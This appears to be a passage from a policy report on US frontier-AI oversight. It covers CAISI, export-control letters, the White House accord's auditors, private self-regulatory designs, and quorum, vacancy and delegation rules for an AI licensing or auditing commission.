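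A House committee approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute could fix the centre's duties, including what it must publish. The Commerce Department can currently change those duties by itself.

### Access before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), delegates its main decision, which models count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The director must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement. The test is classified and measures only a model's cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might not qualify.

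Developers can then let the government examine covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. If the reviewers have not finished after 30 days, the order does not stop the developer from sharing the model with those partners.

The administration presented the detailed framework to leading AI companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that a mixture of officials, rather than one agency, would run the reviews. One source told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define its two main criteria, "state-of-the-art" capability and national-security risk. The framework also appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Democratic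 Representative Lori Trahan argued that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

### Two models withdrawn by letter

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a stronger power when Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

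The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications alongside Commerce, and each can object. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that such a letter did not need the other departments' formal approval. Lutnick therefore used his own authority to impose what was effectively a product ban.

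Lutnick also decided when to lift the restriction. In late June he found Anthropic's safeguards adequate and allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, he removed it for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

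The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis, according to the law and policy site Just Security, was a 2018 export-control statute that the Commerce Department has often used to restrict sales of chip technology to China. A Harvard Law Review blog essay questioned whether giving people access to a model counts as an export under the department's rules. That question remains unresolved because the dispute ended in negotiation.

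Kessler said the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that does such work. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. Because CAISI's findings are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the evidence justified the letter. A dissenting member of a commission could at least have said publicly that the evidence did not justify it.

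Speed is the best argument for giving one person this power. If a newly released model can help people attack hospitals or banks, a delay of weeks could be harmful, and a commission without a quorum could not act. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that an official could use the same power to favour one company over a competitor, without rules, disclosure or a clear route to court.

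The letter also put pressure on other developers to comply with voluntary measures. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order.

### The accord's auditors

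On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to what is now called the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

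Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's new AI task force, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for studying AI policy, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

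The task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

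Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but a public body inspects their work. It is also unclear who is qualified to do these audits. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, studied a similar requirement in a proposal by OpenAI and found that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". Khan thought that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

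*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government check frontier AI systems itself at first and hand over the work only when a healthy private market for it exists. That would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to be larger and more stable than it is now.

The table sets out who controls each of these decisions.

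| Decision | Who makes it | Who can replace that person or firm | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is "covered" | NSA director | The president | The model stays outside the framework |
| Whether a model needs an export licence | Commerce Secretary | The president | The model stays available |
| What CAISI tests and publishes | Its acting head and White House officials | The administration | The developer can release the model untested |
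| Whether a company's controls work | An auditor the company hires | The company | The company faces no set penalty |

In every row, the developer can continue if the body does not act, whereas a nuclear developer cannot build until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves. An empty post at CAISI therefore does little harm to AI companies, and they have less reason than a reactor developer to press for an appointment.

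### A private regulator under the SEC

Several people have proposed replacing these arrangements with a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers must join and fund. FINRA makes rules for its members under the SEC's supervision.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but models would later have to pass before they could be released in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a FINRA-style body that would report to the SEC.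 The September accord created no such body.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see industry funding as the first difficulty. They compare it to the way banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this by giving public members more seats than industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts over time. Even an independent board can learn little, because developers now decide for each release what outside testers may see. Nguyen and her colleagues propose multiyear agreements that cover both funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

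If the SEC were the supervisor, its quorum rule would allow a sole remaining member to rewrite the safety rules for every frontier developer in the country. The SEC would also need expertise in computer security and biology that it does not have.

### The accounting board as a precedent

The SEC already supervises the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that was meant to be independent. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members to staggered five-year terms, and Congress originally let the SEC remove them only for good cause.

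In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the board members' protection against removal without cause. The Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause, so the board's members had two layers of protection from removal by the president. The Court left the board in place but allowed the SEC to remove its members at will.

Since then, control of the board has tended to change with control of the SEC. In 2017, under a Republican chair, the SEC replaced all five members. In June 2021, under a Democratic chair, it removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke, and announced it would seek candidates for every seat. Only one of the remaining members kept a seat. In July 2025, the next Republican SEC chair asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did.

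The board changed direction without losing its quorum. Staggered terms are meant to slow a complete change of membership, but they do little if the supervisor can end them early. A frontier AI body whose members the SEC could dismiss would probably change direction in the same way, particularly now that *Slaughter* lets the president dismiss most commissioners at will.

### A board that only its members can change

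*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published in Lawfare, proposes a private oversight board supervised by a federal agency. Thomas accepts that presidents will control the agency, so he relies on the board for independence. Only the board could remove its governors, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The agency could veto new governors before they took office but could not dismiss them afterwards. For the supervising agency, Thomas prefers one built out of CAISI to the SEC.

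Developers would elect the industry governors. Each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and this rule would keep out candidates whom either side strongly opposed.

It would also let either side keep seats empty. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. On an AI board with the same split, five industry governors could block any independent candidate by withholding their votes, because a majority of the ten is six. If three independent governors' terms ended and the two sides could not agree on successors, industry would have a majority of ten to nine, and developers could keep filling the industry seats by election. The supervisor could not fill the empty seats, because a veto can only stop an appointment.

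Thomas does not provide a holdover rule or a deadline for filling a seat, either of which would reduce this risk. He also does not set a quorum or list the grounds on which governors could remove a colleague, so a majority might be able to expel a persistent critic. A statute could supply these details, which matter more here than on an ordinary commission because nobody outside the board could correct the problem.

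### How far a private body can use public power

The private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, also prevents Congress from giving a private body government power to use on its own. The body can propose rules and do much of the work, but a government agency must have real authority over it.

The regulation of horse racing shows how courts apply the doctrine. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for the sport, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could reject a rule that conflicted with the statute but could not rewrite it. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC had too little control, because the private authority made the final decisions on policy. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended arrangement for rulemaking but not for enforcement, because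 the authority could investigate and penalise people before the FTC became involved. Two other appeals courts upheld the enforcement powers, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

Thomas builds his design around these limits. The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could ask the board for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the board's response was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules itself. Developers could appeal the board's decisions to the supervisor and then to a federal court. To stop a president from using the supervisor to take over, Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules and require it to give reasons.

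But each power that makes the body lawful also makes it less independent. A president who cannot dismiss the governors could still direct the supervisor to reject their rules, or leave the supervisor without a head willing to sign them. Either step would block new rules, even if every seat on the private board were filled.

A challenger could also argue that the governors are federal officers, because they would make binding rules for an industry that Congress required to join. In the PCAOB case both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, despite its private form. If a court took the same view of an AI board, the rule that only governors can remove governors would be very hard to defend.

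### When the evaluator misses its deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, which Khan examined, would keep model evaluation in government by making CAISI a permanent institution. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

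CAISI would have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff, computers or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Electricity rates similarly take effect when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission fails to act, although customers can sometimes get refunds later.

Suppose CAISI has enough staff to evaluate two models a month and the deadline is 30 days. If three developers submit models in the same week, one model will reach the public before CAISI has finished evaluating it. Competing developers often release models close together, so CAISI would be most likely to fall behind when several models were about to be released. Congress or a president could also weaken the requirement without repealing it, by leaving posts unfilled.

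Limited funding could make it hard to hire enough technical staff. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the budget would cover about 100 engineers, with nothing left for secure computers or other staff. Government salaries are much lower, but they might attract fewer good engineers.

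Khan objects that under OpenAI's rule "the consequence of the regulator being too busy is that the model ships". She suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. She also recognises that OpenAI's approach is meant to avoid letting one government office decide what a company may release. If release required approval and CAISI lost its director or its budget, a harmless model could wait indefinitely, as mergers in India nearly did. An extension would ease that problem only if it eventually ended, and the law would still need a rule for what happens when it does.

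Eight days after OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic proposed a different system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. An understaffed evaluator would be a greater problem for developers, and a smaller one for the public, than under OpenAI's proposal.

### Late appointments in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grants binding powers, but the EU has had difficulty getting enough people in place to use them. Under the Act, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including those that employers use to choose between job applicants.

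The AI Office has no members or quorum. Its staff prepare cases, but the European Commission holds the legal powers. The Commission has one member from each of the 27 EU countries and acts by majority. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A single vacancy among the 27 members makes little difference, and staffing is the more likely constraint. The Commission announced in 2024 that the office would have more than 140 staff, but a year later it reported just over 125, working on research funding and industrial policy as well as enforcement.

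The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The office had that year to recruit and to learn from companies that co-operated, but it could not fine any that refused.

The EU AI Act required each member state to name its national authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour, had applied since February. In countries without an authority, companies were bound by the bans, but no regulator had power under the Act to enforce them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because national authorities and technical standards were not ready.

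The division of labour limited the damage. A country that failed to appoint anyone could not delay the supervision of frontier models, because the Commission was responsible for it.

### Trustees at Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, is a private overseer that no president can dismiss. It elects a majority of the company's board. The trustees are meant to represent the public interest when it conflicts with profit, and they have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, as Thomas's governors largely would.

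The trust began with five trustees. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with his job leading the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments on AI policy. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The trust then had three trustees until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, joined in June 2025.

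Despite the vacancies, the three remaining trustees elected two company directors during those 14 months. But three people were making choices designed for five, and nobody outside the trust could make them fill the empty places. Another reason for both departures was that few people understand AI and are independent of the companies, and governments and research institutes want the same people.

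The trust's power is indirect because it chooses directors, who oversee the managers who decide whether to release a model. It does not test models or publish audits, and it covers only one company. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, so the trustees' powers were not fully secure even though their seats were.

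## Rules for a body that licenses or audits AI

A public commission could be sturdier than Anthropic's trust or the officials who now oversee AI in Washington, if Congress wrote its procedural rules carefully. Congress could create a licensing commission, whose approval developers would need before releasing a frontier model, or an auditing commission, which would inspect developers and publish its findings but could not stop a release. Some rules suit one of these bodies better than the other.

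### Number of seats

Extra seats make a commission less likely to lose its quorum through ordinary vacancies. Suppose each seat is empty 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the quorum is a majority of all the seats. A three-seat body lacks a quorum when at least two seats are empty. The chance that exactly two are empty is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9 per cent, and the chance that all three are empty is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, for a total of about 22 per cent. The chance of lacking a quorum falls to 16 per cent with five seats and 13 per cent with seven.

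The calculation assumes that members leave for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a new job. That assumption fails if one person can dismiss several members at once. Suppose a president dismisses everyone from the other party, and a party-balance rule limits the president's own party to a bare majority of the seats. The body then has a quorum only if all of that party's seats are filled. On a five-seat body, the chance that all three are filled is 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so the body lacks a quorum 66 per cent of the time.

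| Seats | Quorum | Time without a quorum, independent vacancies | Time without a quorum, minority seats all empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 22% | 51% |
| 5 | 3 | 16% | 66% |
| 7 | 4 | 13% | 76% |

When the minority seats are empty, the largest body is the most fragile. On these assumptions, a three-seat body is safer than one with five or seven seats if presidents keep the minority seats empty more than about 26 per cent of the time.

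A larger body may also be harder to fill, because few people both understand frontier AI and have no financial ties to its developers. If this difficulty raised the vacancy rate of a seven-seat body to 40 per cent, the body would lack a quorum 29 per cent of the time, even without mass dismissals. Five seats are a reasonable compromise, but the number of seats matters less than who can remove the members.

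### Quorum and voting rule

If the quorum is based only on the members in office, vacancies could eventually let one person license every frontier model. A fixed number is safer, even though vacancies could then leave the body unable to act. Bednar and Phillips would make a fixed number the default for all federal commissions by amending the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act. A quorum would be a majority of all seats unless a commission's own statute says otherwise, and a majority of the members attending could then decide.

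Bednar and Phillips's default would still let two of five members approve a model. Congress could instead require three votes in favour, however many members attend. It has written voting rules for only 22 of the 76 commissions they studied, and five of those rules require a fixed number of votes.

If a commission needs three votes to act and has only three members in office, each member has a veto. That may be acceptable when the commission is deciding whether to license a new and more capable model, but it would be dangerous when deciding whether to investigate an accident. A statute can set different thresholds, such as three votes to license a model and a simple majority of those present to open an investigation.

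Bednar and Phillips also suggest that a commission with a party-balance rule should have a quorum only if its current members come from at least two parties. Their version depends on who holds office rather than who attends, so minority members could not block a vote by staying away. But a president could shut the commission down by dismissing them. Shutting down a licensing commission would stop new approvals, which a president who favours AI development would want to avoid, while shutting down an auditing commission would only end its critical reports.

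### Who appoints, and for how long

The president would have to nominate the members of a federal licensing commission, because *Buckley* bars Congress from appointing officials with licensing powers. Other officials can also appoint members of a body that only advises. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, for example, each appoint two members of the Social Security Advisory Board. Fourteen of the 76 commissions have at least one member appointed by someone other than the president.

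Dividing appointments this way stops one person from emptying a body by refusing to act. That protection is weaker if one authority must accept another's nominees. The legislature's nominees to South Korea's communications regulator needed the president's acceptance and did not get it. Each appointing authority should therefore be able to fill its own seats without anyone else's consent.

Congress can also set a deadline for nominations, as it has for four commissions. For the nuclear-weapons safety board, the president has 180 days after a term expires to nominate somebody or explain the delay to a Senate committee. Nobody can enforce this deadline, and the board still fell to one member.

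Holdovers are more dependable because they need no new decision by the president or the Senate. Bednar and Phillips recommend the nuclear-weapons safety board's rule, which lets members stay past their terms only while they are needed for a quorum. This encourages turnover without letting an expired term shut down the body.

The rule did not help that board in 2025, because the board had already lost its quorum by the time its acting chair's term ended. An AI statute should let members stay past their terms whenever their departure would end the body's quorum or its sub-quorum authority. A president who likes the current members might then never replace them, so the statute could limit the extension to, say, two years.

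### Two ways to bridge a gap

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven seats and needs five votes for certain actions. Since 2002, the Federal Reserve Act has let the governors take those actions by unanimous vote when fewer than five are in office. Unanimity makes up for some of the missing scrutiny, because one doubtful member can block the action. But the clause sets no minimum number of governors, so on its wording a single governor could act alone. An AI body with a similar rule should require at least two members.

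A stricter clause covers emergency loans when the Board cannot reach some governors. At least two governors must be available, and all who are available must take part and agree. They must find that the borrower cannot get enough credit elsewhere, that the loan is necessary to prevent or reduce serious economic harm, and that it cannot wait until they reach their colleagues. They must write down their main findings and send copies to the absent governors and the chairs of two congressional committees. The Board must also be able to demand repayment at any time, which makes the decision easier to reverse.

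The Board's own rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), also lets any three governors designated by the chair act without a quorum if they are unanimous. This is convenient when members are travelling, but a chair could choose three allies.

The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, uses officials from outside the board. It lacked a quorum from July 2015 to May 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). Staff can currently approve only transactions below $25 million. The bank blamed the lack of a quorum for its failure to cover its costs from its own revenue in every fiscal year from 2018 to 2025, so the effects lasted long after the quorum returned.

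Congress responded in 2019 by providing for a temporary board, described in the U.S. Code's *Management of Bank*. If the bank lacks a quorum for 120 consecutive days during a president's term, its remaining directors form the temporary board with the US trade representative and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce. This board can approve transactions but cannot change the bank's policies. If all its members belong to one party, the president must add somebody from another "to the extent practicable". The temporary board dissolves when the quorum returns or the president's term ends.

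Vacancies are unlikely to disable this arrangement, because cabinet posts rarely stay empty and acting officials can fill them. But it would reduce an AI licensing commission's independence more than it reduces the bank's, because the president can already remove the bank's directors at will. A president could leave the commission's seats empty for four months and then have cabinet members decide which models can be released.

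The legal basis for the temporary board expires on 31 December 2026. A bill drafted in August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *EXIM Bank Continuity in Competitiveness Act* (2026), would make that basis permanent and shorten the wait to 60 days. The bank's general authority expires on the same date, and on 1 December Congress had still not decided whether to renew it, as Fitzgerald reported in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026).

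### What staff may decide

Delegation lets routine work continue when a commission loses its quorum, but if commissioners delegated everything, staff could settle major disputes that Congress wanted several confirmed members to debate. The Federal Reserve Act lets the Board delegate most functions by a published order or rule, but not rulemaking. One governor's vote is enough to make the Board review what staff have done.

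A similar clause would have helped the two FCC commissioners who could not get a vote on their staff's data-roaming decision. It also lets a lone dissenter delay routine cases. The body could limit this by requiring members to request a review within ten days and leaving the staff's decision in force during the review.

Feinstein and Nou propose similar safeguards because they found that agencies rarely withdraw delegations. Agencies would set up a process for reviewing staff decisions, put expiry dates on delegations and re-examine them when a new president takes office. Re-examination would also give incoming commissioners a list of what staff can decide in their name.

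If staff's authority to renew licences expired while the commission had no quorum, nobody could extend it, and renewals would stop, which the delegation was meant to prevent. The expiry period should therefore pause when the quorum is lost and resume when it returns, with at least 60 days remaining so that new members have time to act.

Staff with delegated powers also need valid appointments. In many commissions the chair chooses senior staff, but Croston (2014) argues in *The Chairman or the Board* that the Constitution gives this power to the full commission. Croston bases this argument on the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on the accounting board, which treated the SEC's commissioners jointly as the head of their agency. If Croston is right, a commission without a quorum could not replace a licensing director who resigned. A commission should therefore appoint a deputy with authority to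 take over while it still has a quorum.

The rules should limit what a body can do without a quorum. Bednar and Phillips oppose any rulemaking in that situation, because Congress gives commissions that power expecting several people to debate its use. Existing rules differ greatly on other decisions. The sole member of the Merit Systems Protection Board can only refer cases to staff for possible settlement, while the FTC's general counsel can exercise many of the commission's powers if no commissioners remain.

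Staff of a depleted AI commission should be able to test models, inspect developers, collect accident reports and enforce existing conditions, but not relax a safety standard. The privacy board's rules allow a sole member to withhold reports, and an auditing body needs protection against this. Its statute could require staff to publish finished reports within 60 days, with a note that members have not voted on them and room for any member to object. Staff would still have to remove classified material and details that could help attackers.

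### When nobody decides

What a president gains by emptying the commission depends on what happens to applications it doesn't act on. If models are approved automatically after a deadline, a president who opposes regulation can dismiss the members and let every application through. If models stay barred until the commission approves them, the same dismissals stop new releases, and developers have a strong reason to demand appointments. A president who wanted to halt AI development could exploit that rule, but the political damage would be obvious.

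Continued prohibition also harms people who would have benefited from a safe model. Bednar and Phillips recommend letting people with cases before a commission go to court when it has no quorum, and doing the same for licence applicants could reduce the delay. This would suit a dismissed federal employee, whose claim a judge can decide, but it is less suitable for a licence because the judge would have to decide without the commission's findings whether a model was safe.

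The body could also grant provisional approval. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can let a new electricity rate take effect and order refunds later, but an AI developer cannot reverse the harm from a cyberattack or recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Provisional approval is therefore reasonable only when the developer runs the model on its own computers, limits who can use it and can switch it off.

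### Three decisions

The table applies these choices to a five-seat licensing commission that needs three votes to approve a new model. "Depleted" means two members remain. The time limits are illustrative.

| Decision | Full commission | Depleted commission | No members | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine licence renewal | Staff, unless one member asks for a vote | Staff | Staff | The old licence continues for up to a year |
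| First licence for a more capable model | Commissioners, with three votes in favour | After 120 days, a temporary board, if staff find that the model meets existing standards | The same temporary board | The model stays unreleased |
| Emergency order to stop deployment | The chief safety official for 14 days, then commissioners | Both members together, or the safety official, for 14 days, then a court | The safety official for 14 days, then a court | The model stays in use |

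A renewal is routine if the model and its safeguards have not changed and no serious accident has occurred. Staff can apply existing standards to it, and the public already faces whatever risk the model poses. If staff miss the deadline, the old licence should continue, as a nuclear reactor's does when its operator applies for renewal in time. Because an old licence may not reflect new evidence, staff should be able to add temporary conditions, and the extension should end after a year.

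Commissioners should decide whether to grant the first licence for a more capable model, because no earlier decision has settled that question. The three-vote rule should still apply when only three or four commissioners are in office. If fewer than three remain, staff can finish the evaluation but should not issue the licence.

The temporary board would prevent an indefinite wait, but it should have less freedom than the Export-Import Bank's temporary board. It could approve a model only if staff had found in writing that the model met standards adopted by a quorum. The licence would expire after a year unless the commission regained its quorum and ratified it. A model that raised a risk the standards did not cover would have to wait for a quorum. A president could still pressure staff to make a favourable finding, so the commission should publish the finding and any staff objections, except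 for sensitive technical details.

An AI commission could authorise its chief safety official to stop a model's deployment on evidence of serious and immediate danger, because speed matters most in an emergency. There is a precedent in medical device regulation. Congress gave the secretary of health power to recall dangerous devices, and in 2001 the head of the Food and Drug Administration delegated that power to sixteen career officials, according to Feinstein and Nou.

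The order should require written findings, as the Federal Reserve's emergency loans do, with copies to every commissioner and to Congress. A commission with a quorum could cancel the order at any time or vote to extend it. Without a quorum, the agency would have to ask a federal judge to extend it. The judge would decide whether the agency's evidence justified a temporary ban, which would be easier than deciding a licensing case.

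The 14-day limit protects developers from one official's mistake, but a dangerous model could return on the fifteenth day if the judge refused an extension. A longer limit would reduce that risk but increase the damage from a mistaken or politically motivated order. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary kept two Anthropic models under restriction for 18 days without publishing reasons. Under this proposal, he would have had to defend the decision in court after 14 days.

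Thomas would leave suspensions after release mainly to the government agency that supervises the private board. The developer could then sue a publicly accountable official, but an agency with little contact with day-to-day testing might react more slowly.

### What needs a statute, and what *Slaughter* changed

A commission can write many of its own procedures, but later members can rewrite them. The rules that protect the commission from its own members or the president therefore belong in a statute.

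| Rule | Where it belongs | Effect of *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of seats and party-balance rule | Statute | The president can empty the minority seats |
| Quorum and voting rule | Statute | No direct effect |
| Removal protection | Statute | Probably invalid for a licensing body, uncertain for one that only advises |
| Holdovers | Statute | The president can dismiss a member who stays on |
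| Ban on dismissals that break the quorum | Statute or court ruling | In serious doubt |
| Unanimity rule or temporary board | Statute | No direct effect |
| Delegation to staff | Statute for the power and its limits, commission rules for details | Job protection for powerful staff is easier to challenge |
| Default on inaction and access to court | Statute | No direct effect |

Before the ruling, Bednar and Phillips proposed that courts require a president to wait for the Senate to confirm a replacement before removing a member whose departure would break the quorum. They reasoned that the removal power comes partly from the president's duty to carry out the laws, so a president should not use it to stop an agency from carrying them out. The argument is appealing but hard to reconcile with a ruling that lets presidents dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The D.C. Circuit had also not been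 persuaded by a similar argument about the privacy board.

The Federal Reserve's exception is unlikely to help an AI commission, because the ruling behind it was narrow, as Bomboy noted in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026), a National Constitution Center blog post.

The safest rules after *Slaughter* are those that do not depend on a particular person staying in office. A president can dismiss a commissioner, but the dismissal does not reduce a three-vote requirement to two or approve a barred application.

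### A single head instead

Congress could avoid quorums by giving the agency a single Senate-confirmed director. Even if that post were empty 30 per cent of the time, an acting director could usually keep issuing licences, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act covers most agency heads who serve alone. A tied vote could not delay an emergency order, and the public would know whom to blame for a bad decision.

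In the 1930s the Brownlow Committee, which President Roosevelt set up to study government management, concluded that commissions had failed as managers. A later task force for former President Hoover's commission on government organisation doubted that a bureau chief could "report to five or more masters". It recommended that the chair run each commission's administration while the full commission kept control of major decisions.

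*Slaughter* strengthens the case for a single director. Congress used to accept the slowness of commissions partly in exchange for independence from the president. If the president can dismiss every member, a commission loses much of that independence but can still deadlock, while a single director would at least make the president's control obvious.

Agencies with long vacancies at the top receive lower ratings, which suggests that acting directors are not a full substitute for confirmed ones. If a director refused to license a dangerous model, a president could also replace them that same day with someone willing to license it. Replacing three commissioners would take longer, and those who remained could publish their reasons for objecting.

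The choice between a single director and a commission depends partly on the body's main job. An agency that mostly renews licences and responds to emergencies needs speed and continuity, which favour a single director. An auditing body has little power beyond its credibility, which favours a commission whose members hold different views. A vacancy on an auditing commission also does less immediate damage, because no developer needs its approval.

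Congress could combine the two by giving licensing to a director and creating a separate board to review each licence for a more capable model. The board would have 30 days to publish its opinion, including any dissents. The director would have to answer the opinion in writing before deciding, but would not have to follow it. If the board had no quorum, its members could publish individual opinions and the director could proceed after the 30 days, so nobody could stop licensing by leaving the board's seats empty.
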